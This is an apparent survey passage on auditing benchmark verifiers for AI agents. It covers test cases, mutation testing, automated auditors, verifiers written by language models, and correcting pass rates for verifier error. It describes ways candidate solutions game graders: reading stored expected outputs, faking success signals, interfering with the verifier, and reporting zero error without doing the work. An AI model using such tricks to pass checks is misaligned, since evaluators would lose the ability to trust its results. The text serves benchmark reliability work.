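The researchers looked for false assumptions by giving a GPT-6 Astra agent several hours to refute one or to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible. The project assumed 48 earlier results at the time. The agent did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found that two of the assumed results were wrong. The Lean version of one did not match its source. The other matched its source exactly, but the published claim was false. The researchers corrected both and later proved many of the other assumed results in Lean, which reduced the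 number that people have to check by hand.

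## Testing a verifier before it is used

The agent that attacked the Wolf-space proof found two false assumptions that Lean's kernel could not have caught. People can attack any verifier in much the same way before relying on it. They collect answers already known to be right or wrong, including wrong answers designed to pass, and check whether the verifier classifies each one correctly.

### Nine programs for the first verifier

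The verifier for second-largest numbers runs each program on the lines "3 9 7", "10 -4 2" and "8 6". Suppose its author writes nine candidate programs and uses the specification to label each one before running the verifier.

| What the program does | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drops repeats, sorts, prints the second from the end (reference solution) | PASS | PASS |
| Finds the two largest different values in a loop | PASS | PASS |
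| Works with decimals and prints "7.0" | PASS | FAIL |
| Prints the largest number | FAIL | FAIL |
| Sorts the numbers as text, so that 2 comes after 10 | FAIL | FAIL |
| Prints the second-smallest number | FAIL | FAIL |
| Sorts without dropping repeats | FAIL | PASS |
| Prints the last number on the line | FAIL | PASS |
| Looks up its input in the verifier's file and prints the stored output | FAIL | PASS |

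The label and the verifier's verdict disagree in four cases, and the author settles each one by checking the specification. The specification does not set a number format, so the author should either compare outputs as numbers or add a format to the task. It requires repeated numbers to be counted once, so the tests need a line with repeats.

The program that prints the last number passes by accident, because the second-largest number comes last in all three tests. Adding the line "5 5 3" would catch the program that keeps repeats, but the one that prints the last number would still pass, since the right answer is again last. The line "4 9 9 1" catches both. More lines won't stop the program that looks up the answers, so the author has to move the stored outputs where the program can't read them.

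When a verifier accepts a result labelled incorrect, sometimes the label is wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made 133 altered versions of correct results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example by cutting a solution script short or multiplying a number in an output file by 1.1. The official tests accepted 44 of them. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement of their task, so only 10 were false acceptances.

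### Building cases for a whole benchmark

Yin and colleagues built 4,993 such cases for the 222 tasks in VerifierBench and use them to score verifiers written by language models. The cases include the 222 reference solutions and 1,344 other correct answers, of which 840 differ from the reference only in presentation and 504 solve the task in another way. The 2,629 ordinary mistakes include unfinished work, answers with one wrong value, and answers that complete the task but break something else. The remaining 798 cases are attacks, which exploit a gap in the checks, fake a sign of success or interfere with the verifier.

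A program can produce many of these cases. Xin rewrote answer keys to get correct answers, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues similarly modified the reference solutions of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. They added a harmless step, such as an extra query, to get another correct run. They removed a step or slightly changed a value to get a *near miss*, a wrong run that almost completes the task.

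The official verifier accepted all the harmless variations, and on 89 tasks it also rejected every wrong run. On 33 others, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near miss and on average rejected only 53% of the near misses. On the remaining 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, as it did on the refusal tasks in the original τ-bench.

The same idea works for code. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches in DeepSWE. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete patches still received full marks.

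### The six checks of Verifier4Verifier

The labels and the verifier can both be wrong, so Yin and colleagues test them together in a six-check procedure called Verifier4Verifier.

*Replay* runs the verifier on every case and compares its verdict with the label, as in the table above. It catches ordinary false acceptances and false rejections. The verdict and the label can agree and both be wrong, because the people who wrote the cases may have misread the task in the same way as the verifier's author.

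A *repeatability* check reruns the verifier on the same case from the same starting state to catch verdicts that depend on timing or chance. For one Terminal-Bench task, the records of 27 runs include opposite verdicts on the same case.

*Provenance* links each recorded verdict to the exact contents of the case and the version of the verifier, so that outdated results can be detected. For example, if the small verifier's author added the line "4 9 9 1" but kept the old verdicts, the record would still show a pass for the program that prints the last number.

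Testing *input-label consistency* means looking for cases in which the verifier receives identical information but should return opposite verdicts, because no program can get both right. The refusal tasks in τ-bench have this problem if the verifier receives only the database, so the designers also have to give it the conversation.

*Trivial baselines* are deliberately bad verifiers that the test cases must expose. One accepts everything, one rejects everything, and one accepts only the reference solution. Exposing them takes, respectively, at least one wrong answer, one correct answer, and one correct answer that differs from the reference. SWE-bench's rule for admitting tasks doesn't require the last of these, so a verifier that accepted only the developer's fix would qualify.

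*Mutation testing* means deliberately making a small change to a program to see whether any of its tests then fail. Here the program is the verifier. The researchers remove one of its checks, or replace a condition with one that is always true, and at least one test case must then get a different verdict.

Without the line "8 6", the small verifier accepts the program that prints the second-smallest number. Without "10 -4 2", it accepts the program that sorts numbers as text. Removing "3 9 7" changes none of the nine verdicts, which could mean that the test is redundant or that the nine programs are too similar. Here the programs are too similar, because none of them prints the number closest to zero, a mistake that only "3 9 7" would catch.

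Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes, and their test cases exposed all of them. A change counted as exposed only if the changed verifier returned a valid but different verdict, so crashes did not count. Disabling one check changes nothing if another still rejects the same answer, so the researchers sometimes disabled the overlapping check in both versions before comparing them. For 87 of the changes, the detailed evidence they document comes from such pairs. They chose the kinds of change by hand, between 2 and 11 per task, so the result covers only the faults they thought of.

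### What the checks removed

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from seven benchmarks and excluded 45, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Tasks excluded | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | The program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | The check looked for a browser alert, and a browser that failed to start counted as "no alert" |
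| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Repeated runs gave opposite verdicts |
| BFCL | 5 | The answer key contradicted the task's rules on default arguments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | The program misread "<-" in the log as a test result, and gave full credit when it counted no tests |

Several of these programs treated missing evidence as success. When a test framework skips a test, for instance because a dependency is not installed, the test provides no evidence about the candidate. In SWE-bench, the combined fault let a patch pass even though it changed nothing.

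The 45 exclusions are 17% of the tasks, but 35 of them came from a single fault in shared code, and one repair might have saved most of those tasks. A reviewer who read the 35 task folders one by one could easily have missed the fault, because it was in the code that interpreted the test results.

An audit's result also depends on which tasks and cases the auditors choose. Yin and colleagues excluded none of their 32 τ²-bench tasks, while Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that the checks on 57 of 146 could pass an agent that did nothing or got the task slightly wrong.

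### Errors that the reference shares with the verifier

Many benchmark builders test a verifier only by running the reference solution and confirming that it passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can miss. In its benchmark, ReviveBench, agents restore software that no longer runs, or rebuild engineering and business software from a specification. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers found 28 defects in their own verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. They had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

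The researchers don't report how many checks they examined, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 28 defects. They also noticed many of the defects because a capable model had failed, and looking at failures makes false rejections easier to find than false acceptances.

Running a reference solution through a verifier can't reveal an error that the two share. One task was to build a program that runs industrial controllers, which read their inputs and update their outputs in repeated cycles called scans. The reference program implemented a rule about delays incorrectly, but it passed perfectly because the verifier used its output as the key. The researchers discovered the error only when three models produced identical logs that were one scan earlier than the key. The specification's worked example matched the models' logs.

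To prevent this, Liu, Dai and colleagues recommend working out some expected results by hand from the specification. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports similar errors in benchmarks on policy-based decisions, where the process that generated the reference answer and the one that rechecked it contained the same mistake.

### Solving the task as instructed

A reference solution can also pass because it uses a more accurate method than the one the task prescribes. Suppose the task is to estimate the area under one arch of a sine curve by dividing it into ten strips and treating the top of each as a straight line. The exact area is 2, and the prescribed method gives about 1.984, an error of 0.8%. If the verifier allows an error of only 0.1%, a reference solution that uses the exact formula will pass, but every model that follows the instructions correctly will fail.

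An *achievability probe* checks whether the prescribed method can meet each case's tolerance by solving the case with that method and measuring the error. When Liu, Dai and colleagues first ran one, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. They also deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was reachable.

Comparing the models' answers with one another exposed other errors. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the answer key, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement among models is only a reason to investigate, because models can share a mistake. In another case, four candidates agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The program that generated the key had repaired a shape whose outline crossed itself, and the grading program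 had not, so the two programs measured different shapes.

The two false acceptances show why the test cases should include attacks. In one, the verifier accepted any program that passed at least 90% of its cases, so 12 correct circuits out of 13 earned full marks even though the thirteenth had a proven error. A tolerance makes sense for rounding, but not when one failure proves that the answer is wrong.

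The other task was to write a program that simulates the flow of a fluid. The specification gave exact formulas for the test problems, and the verifier accepted the program's own report of its error. Once the researchers had corrected the name of one output, a program could pass without simulating anything by evaluating the formulas and reporting an error of zero. The researchers had previously cited the scores on this task as evidence that models had written real simulations, and they withdrew that claim. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the verifier did not require them to. The fix is for the verifier to calculate the error from the program's output.

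### Mutation scores for test suites

Mutation testing can also measure how strict a test suite is. A tool makes small changes to the reference solution, rather than to the verifier, and the test suite should reject the altered programs, called *mutants*. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite rejects.

*CodeAssay* combines this measure with a human audit. One researcher wrote the Python tasks, and another tried to break the reference solutions and tests. The auditor had to reproduce every counterexample before recording it. Of the first 138 tasks, 87 had at least one defect. In 59, the auditor found a wrong program that passed the tests. In 28, the tests required behaviour missing from the description, and in 7, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

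The repairs barely changed the average pass rate, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. A stable average can therefore hide large changes in how models compare.

After the repairs, the researchers made 4,008 mutants of the reference solutions. The full test suites rejected 82.6% of them. Models see about half of the tests while they work and are graded only on the hidden half, which alone rejected 74.8% of the mutants. Both rates are lower than the full suites' statement coverage, which is 98.5%.

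The scores are minimums because some mutants are still correct programs. For example, a program might find the largest number by replacing its current best whenever it sees a larger one. A mutant that also replaces it when the two are equal prints the same result on every input, so no fair test could reject it. The researchers did not identify such mutants, so it is unclear how many of the 1,009 mutants that passed the hidden tests reveal real gaps in those tests.

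### Human reviewers and automated auditors

Careful human review is slow and still misses faults. According to the blog post *every benchmark is broken*, reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2. Buchanan and colleagues later found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks.

Language models can check large numbers of benchmark tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent that converts tasks from different benchmarks to a common format and looks for faults in their instructions, environments and grading. In its static mode, the agent reads the files without running anything. Across 168 benchmarks, it reported critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks.

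BenchGuard, another automated auditor, compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment with one another. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of human review. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 of the defects it found. One task's instructions specified one data file, but the reference solution read another. Another task required molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grading script searched for drug names.

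On 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench, five models using BenchGuard matched 20 of the 24 faults that experts had found independently. The audit cost less than $15, about 30 cents per task. The match rate measures recall, the share of known faults that the auditor finds. Tu and colleagues could not measure how many of BenchGuard's other findings were false alarms, because the experts' list may be incomplete. They also warn that BenchGuard's confidence scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such findings are real.

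*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests auditors on defects that maintainers acknowledged when they released corrected versions. Counting any flag on a defective task as a detection overstates recall by up to 54 percentage points. An auditor that flagged every task for a random reason would score 100% by this measure, but its reports would not help anyone fix the tasks. When it had to identify the actual fault, GPT-5.4 found between 35% and 60% of the defects, depending on the benchmark.

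Letting GPT-5.4 run the grading harness created a new problem, because when its solution failed, it tended to attribute the failure to its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini was less prone to this. The ReviveBench team had also first attributed failures to the models instead of the benchmark.

Automated auditors also seem better at judging whether a task is clear than whether its tests are sufficient. Aggarwal and Hu cite an auditor, SPICE, that agreed with human annotators on clarity for 87.3% of issues but on test coverage for only 68.5%. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while the agent pipeline did so for 4.1%. Missing tests are probably harder to find because the auditor has to imagine a wrong answer that would pass, whereas a contradiction is visible in the files.

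The best way to settle a report that a verifier accepts a wrong answer is to run the verifier on that answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had an agent audit the verifiers for 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It reported 723 suspected faults. A second agent tried to refute them and failed on 158. The researchers turned 70 of these into test answers and ran them, which confirmed 36 faults and refuted two. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks in the researchers' environment.

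Models are most useful for finding possible faults, which people should then check. *Every benchmark is broken* and the BenchGuard study describe defects that people had missed, but a model's list of defects is not reliable enough to use without review. For simple questions with a stored answer key, a model's list can be more accurate. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and identified invalid ones with 98% precision, though experts still reviewed its judgements.

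### How many test answers are enough

Suppose a verifier rejects all 60 wrong answers in a random sample. This doesn't show that *f*, its false acceptance rate, is zero. If *f* were 5%, the chance of rejecting each wrong answer would be 0.95, and the chance of rejecting all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A rate of 5% is therefore just large enough to be implausible at the usual 95% confidence level. The exact limit is the value that solves

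(1 − *f*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of wrong answers.

| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | Upper limit on *f* at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the verifier accepts one of the 60 wrong answers, the upper limit on its false-acceptance rate rises to 7.7%. The same calculation applies to correct answers, so a verifier that accepts all 60 correct answers in a sample could still have a false-rejection rate of about 5%.

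A benchmark with a separate verifier for each task needs a separate sample of answers to test each one. VerifierBench has thousands of cases in total, but averages only about 15 wrong and 7 correct answers per task. Even if these were random samples, a verifier that judged every answer for its task correctly could still have an *f* as high as 18% and a false-rejection rate as high as 35%.

These limits hold only for answers like those in the sample, since *f* depends on which mistakes the candidates make. Constructed cases can show that a fault exists but not how often it will affect a real model, because they are not a random sample of a model's answers. To measure that, evaluators need to sample answers from each model they intend to test and judge them independently of the verifier.

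The sample must also exclude any answers used to repair the verifier. If the author repairs a verifier until it handles 60 answers correctly, its success on those 60 is no longer evidence of a low error rate. Aggarwal and Hu used 138 tasks to adjust the prompt of their detector for overspecified tests, then measured its errors on the 206 tasks they had set aside.

### What an audit record should contain

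*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The audit trail should describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, any requirements that the tests impose but the tasks don't state, the steps taken against leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a score for that part.

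For an executable verifier, the faults described above suggest some more specific entries:

- the exact versions of the task, the verifier, the grading harness and the test cases
- the number of correct and wrong answers of each kind, where they came from, and how many the verifier misjudged
- each disagreement between a label and a verdict, with the part of the specification that settled it
- the results of repeated runs and of mutation testing, including the changes that no case exposed
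- every excluded or repaired task, with the reason, and the scores before and after.

The entries for individual tasks let other people recalculate a score. Yin and colleagues list all 45 excluded tasks and give a reason for each. OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, not the labels for each task, so other evaluators can't remove the same tasks from their own results.

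Publishing these details is risky because people can use a list of faults to exploit them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge this but publish the faults so that maintainers can repair them. Publishing hidden tests or reference solutions could also put them in the training data of future models. Evaluators can reduce that risk by releasing the verdicts and the reasons for them first, and withholding the test cases until they retire the benchmark.

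Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reports a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, without describing its tasks or how anyone checked them. Outsiders can't determine how much of the remaining 26.9% is due to verifier errors rather than the model's mistakes.

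## Verifiers written by language models

Most tasks that people give to agents come without a verifier, and writing one by hand is slow. A language model can write it instead, but a model that can solve a task may still write a bad verifier for it. An agent needs only one method that works, while the verifier's author has to work out which features of a solution the task requires and which are free choices. If the task is to cancel booking B17, for example, the verifier has to accept a run that finds the booking through the customer's profile, or that words the cancellation reason differently, and still reject a run that also cancels B18.

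Zhang, Bai and colleagues also point out that a coding agent usually finds its mistakes by running tests, but whoever writes a verifier has nothing to test it on, because the candidates it will judge don't exist yet.

### VerifierBench's experiment

Yin and colleagues measured how well models do this. For each of the 222 tasks in VerifierBench, an agent received the instruction and environment that a solver would receive and had 90 minutes to write one verifier. It could not see the reference solution or any of the 4,993 test cases. All 19 models worked in the same agent harness, called Pi. The main score is the normalised balanced accuracy:

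score = TPR + TNR − 100

TPR is the true positive rate, the percentage of correct cases accepted, and TNR is the true negative rate, the percentage of wrong cases rejected. Both are averaged over tasks. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always returns the same verdict scores 0. If every verdict is valid, the score is 100 times the index *J* = *s* − *f*. Crashes and time-outs count as errors on both correct and wrong cases, so a verifier that never returns a verdict scores −100.

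| Model (selection) | Correct cases accepted | Wrong cases rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

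The 19 scores run from 10.6 to 62.1. Overall, every model rejected wrong cases more reliably than it accepted correct ones, though the gap varied by task. On average, the models' verifiers accepted 79% of correct cases for function calls, 40% for code patches, and 28% for an agent's interactions or the state of its environment. For function calls, eight of the 19 models accepted correct cases more reliably than they rejected wrong ones.

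Scores also varied with the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, the best of the 36 combinations of model and harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.9 in Pi but only 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. These comparisons don't isolate the harness, because settings such as reasoning effort also differed. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange, saved the resulting state and used it in the verifier, which judged all 17 cases correctly. In Pi, it never managed to run the exchange, so it based its verifier on a result it had worked out by reasoning alone, and the verifier rejected all nine correct cases.

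### Verifiers that reject everything

Most false rejections came from verifiers that returned FAIL on every case for their task. In the nine models for which Yin and colleagues had detailed records, these verifiers produced between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections. They look strict because they also reject every wrong answer and attack. On the code tasks, 17 of the 19 models had an attack acceptance rate of 0.0%, but these included GPT-5.1, whose verifiers also accepted none of the correct patches.

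GPT-6 Astra usually wrote either a fairly good verifier or a useless one, which its average doesn't show. A separate batch of 222 of its verifiers accepted 64.0% of the correct cases and rejected 95.0% of the wrong ones, but 75 of them rejected everything. The other 147 accepted about 97% of the correct cases and rejected about 92% of the wrong ones, so they were slightly more likely to accept a wrong case than to reject a correct one. The same calculation gives similar results for the three other batches that Yin and colleagues recorded.

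One correct answer is enough to detect a verifier that rejects everything. Running only the reference solution is a weak test of a verifier that people have written carefully, but here it would have caught the verifiers behind most of the false rejections. Evaluators who have a reference solution can therefore discard these verifiers, though they lose about a third of the tasks. The model that writes the verifier has no reference solution, so it has to produce its own correct answer.

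### Why the models' own tests missed the errors

GPT-6 Astra's banking verifier rejected nine correct solutions to a task that involved submitting a customer's credit-card application and recording a reason for closing an account. To catch runs that made unrelated changes, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and had the verifier reject any other. The list omitted a permitted query about the customer's past disputes, so the verifier rejected the query as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without running any of the nine solutions.

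The model wrote a test using a run it considered correct, but the run omitted the dispute query, which the model had overlooked both times. The test returned FAIL because the model had used up its allowance of 20 runs in the environment. The model submitted the verifier anyway and acknowledged that it had not finished checking whether a correct run would pass. A larger allowance might have let the test succeed, but the list would still have been wrong.

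Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, on 12 tasks, to conditions that the task did not impose. For eight of them, including the banking verifier, the model never saw a correct solution pass. For the other eight, it tested the verifier only on solutions that met the unnecessary condition. One task was to fix a database query in Django. To protect the tests from tampering, the verifier rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, a name that Django also uses for ordinary source files. The model's own correct patch edited `query.py` and passed. All four hidden correct patches edited an `__init__.py` file and failed.

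More tests of the same kind or more wrong answers would not have helped. If a wrong patch edits a forbidden file, the verifier correctly rejects it, but because of the edit rather than the error in the patch.

A verifier that passes its self-tests can be worse than one that was never self-tested. On a task about cancelling restaurant bookings, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one verifier in Codex and another in Pi. The Codex verifier passed its self-tests but required the raw text of each call to be JSON, which the task didn't ask for. The self-tests supplied no raw text, so they didn't check this requirement. In Pi, a technical fault stopped the model from running its self-test. The Codex verifier rejected all seven hidden correct cases, while the Pi verifier accepted all seven, and both rejected all 20 wrong ones. Yin and colleagues chose such cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common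 each kind of failure is.

To remedy this, they suggest tracing every condition in the verifier to something in the task and then varying whatever the task leaves open, though they did not test this. Someone other than the verifier's author can also supply the correct answers. *WorkRover* (2026), a system that generates office tasks for training agents, fixes the criteria for success before it reads the reference result. Its verifiers must then accept both the reference and valid alternatives obtained independently.

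Reasoning for longer did not solve the problem. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose by 0.5 points in Pi and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. They generated each set of verifiers only once, so these small differences may be chance. In both harnesses, the score rose on code tasks and fell on tasks about an agent's environment. The limit of 20 runs may partly explain the fall. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the model at high effort in Pi used up its runs before writing a first version of the verifier, so it had none left to test one. This never happened at low effort.

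### Giving the author rules

Zhang, Bai and colleagues try to prevent these errors with better instructions. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to a general coding agent called OpenCode. The first is a list of exactly what the verifier will have access to when it runs, with an instruction to declare a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list can show whether a candidate met it. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, for requirements that a task leaves unstated. The third is a set of nine principles, one of which is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right answers from wrong ones, for example by checking an error's type but not its exact message.

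They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the same model, GLM-5.2, the additions raised OpenCode's kappa from 0.56 to 0.79 on τ²-bench, from 0.68 to 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.34 to 0.47 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The researchers developed Veritas on the tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the Terminal-Bench result is the fairest test of the three, though it covers only 33 tasks.

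On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the correct candidates all came from the reference solution, so a verifier could do well without accepting any other approach. This also makes the test easier than VerifierBench in that respect, but the generated verifiers still erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

### Revising checkers against labelled answers

If evaluators already have some answers with reliable labels, a model can use them to find its mistakes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with a model's answers to a set of tasks, each labelled correct or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python checks, and an answer usually has to pass every check in a set. The program then repeats these steps 20 times:

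1. It picks a promising set, favouring sets that are accurate, small and little explored.
2. A model reads up to ten false acceptances and ten false rejections and diagnoses the faults.
3. A second call to the model uses the diagnosis to write up to three revised sets.
4. The program scores the new sets on the labelled answers.

The final sets contain between one and six checks. The scores are F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, and are consistent with the version that averages the results for correct and wrong answers. With that version, a set that rejects everything scores (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct. The first column of numbers uses this formula, and the other columns are for checks that GPT-5.4 wrote.

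| Benchmark | Rejecting everything | First draft | After revision | Same checks on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.9 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (function calls) | 27.7 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 39.5 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 |

Revision clearly helped on the first three benchmarks, and the 55.0-point gain on function calls was the largest in the study. On IFBench, GPT-5.4's final checks scored little better than rejecting everything would, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 81.5. Across the five models that wrote checks, eight of the 20 first drafts scored within 0.1 points of what rejecting everything would score. Many of them probably did reject everything, as in VerifierBench.

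GPT-5.4 mini's reported gain on IFBench, from 25.7 to 39.5, may not be an improvement. A verifier that accepted everything would score *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 25.7 on this benchmark, and one that rejected everything would score 39.5.

The scores after revision are also optimistic, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the same labelled answers that guided the revisions. The last column is a better test because it uses answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though to the same questions. Much of the improvement carried over on mathematics and code, but none did on function calls.

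Checks fitted to labelled answers can also have little to do with correctness. One of the final checks for code looks for words such as "maybe" and "probably", which presumably appeared more often in wrong programs. A correct program with a hesitant comment would fail that check, and a model could pass it by deleting its comments. The checks also depend on a language model to read each answer and fill in the fields they use. The same answer could get different verdicts if the model filled in those fields differently.

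### Tests written for each submission

Writing any of these verifiers requires anticipating unseen solutions. The validation agent in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) avoids this by writing tests after reading the submission. The benchmark has 100 tasks from real software projects, with short instructions like those a colleague might send. One task is to add support for multi-step tasks to the evaluation framework Harbor. Harbor's developers had their program look for a directory named `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. A test written in advance would have to assume a name, so it would be overspecified unless the instructions gave that name.

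For features like this, an expert writes a recipe that describes what to test without fixing the names. The validation agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the recipe and the submitted patch and writes test scripts that fit the patch. Another model reviews the scripts and can return them for changes. It can also discard the trial if the tests are invalid or seem to help the patch pass. The final scripts run without a model. Tests written in advance still check that existing features work.

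The scripts may test only three kinds of requirement: behaviour that the instructions ask for, practices in the codebase that affect how the software works, and general good practices that have no defensible alternative. Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, said the team first expected a strong coding agent to write good tests from a single prompt, but the agents made many different mistakes. A script could still reject correct work if it wrongly assumed a detail, such as a particular name for a web address.

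Snorkel AI tests the process three times on the reference patch and three times on an empty one, and keeps a task only if all six verdicts are right. This is a fairly weak check. A validation agent that wrongly failed the reference patch 20% of the time would still pass it three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Rejecting an empty patch is also little evidence that the tests would catch a patch that is nearly right. The team also tries several reference solutions, which is a better test for false rejections.

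The main drawback is that results are harder to compare. Suppose two patches for Harbor both sort the steps by name as text, so that step 10 runs before step 2. If the validation agent tests one patch with three steps and the other with twelve, the first passes and the second fails, although they contain the same mistake. The error rates *s* and *f* then depend on which tests each patch happened to receive. Chance differences partly average out over many tasks, but if one model's code were easier for the validation agent to test thoroughly, that model would systematically lose more points for the same mistakes.

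A validation agent that reads the patch may copy its errors. If a patch adds up the rewards from each step when it should average them, the agent might take the sum as the expected result. The recipe and the reviewing model guard against this, but both depend partly on judgement.

Regrading also becomes harder, because generating new tests could change a verdict even if nobody had found a fault. Saving the scripts with each patch makes the original verdict repeatable but doesn't make two patches comparable. The cheaper version of TestJack shares its tests among candidates, but a script that creates a directory named `steps` won't work on a patch that looks for `phases`.

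Evaluators could keep most of the flexibility by fixing the test cases and expected results in advance and letting the model write only the code that connects them to each patch. They would then test every Harbor patch on the same three-step and twelve-step tasks, whatever name the patch used for the directory. This works only when the expected results don't depend on the design, and some of Harbor's do. For example, its developers decided to count a missing reward as zero, but another patch could reasonably treat it as an error.

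## What a pass rate means when the verifier errs

When a verifier makes mistakes, the pass rate usually differs from the share of answers that are correct. Evaluators can work out the difference if they know what share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and what share of correct answers it rejects.

Suppose Model A answers 100 tasks and gets 60 right. The verifier accepts 80% of correct answers (*s* = 0.80) and 10% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.10). It passes 48 of the 60 correct answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 52%. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, the observed pass rate *a* is

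*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For Model A, this is (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

If another model gets 70 tasks right, the verifier passes 56 of those answers and 3 of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of 59%. The true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. The verifier's errors multiply every gap by the same factor, *J* = *s* − *f*, which is 0.7 here. Using more tasks can make up for this; detecting a given true gap takes roughly 1/*J*² times as many, or about twice as many when *J* is 0.7.

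### How far to trust the correction

The correction divides by *J*, so it magnifies uncertainty. Suppose the 52% came from 500 tasks, and the evaluators estimated *s* and *f* by judging 60 correct and 60 wrong answers by hand. The pass rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and the corrected rate about 12. Even if *s* and *f* were known exactly, the corrected rate's margin would be 6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval with the corrected score, and a method for choosing how many correct and wrong answers to label.

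*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *J* is small. With *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.35, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the corrected rate by five points. If *s* equals *f*, the pass rate carries no information about *p*.

For a strong model, an error in estimating *s* matters much more than an error in estimating *f*, because few of the model's answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and *J* is 0.7, an error of 0.05 in *s* shifts the corrected rate by about 6 percentage points, while the same error in *f* shifts it by less than 1.

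Published error rates for the same benchmark can also differ widely. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an audit by the company Datacurve found that DeepSWE's verifiers accepted wrong implementations 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time. The TestJack audit by Yao and colleagues implies that the rate of accepting wrong implementations, *f*, is about 27%. Correcting the pass rate of TestJack's candidates for Datacurve's error rates would leave it at about 46%, while correcting it for TestJack's would lower it to about 26%.

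### When errors reverse a ranking

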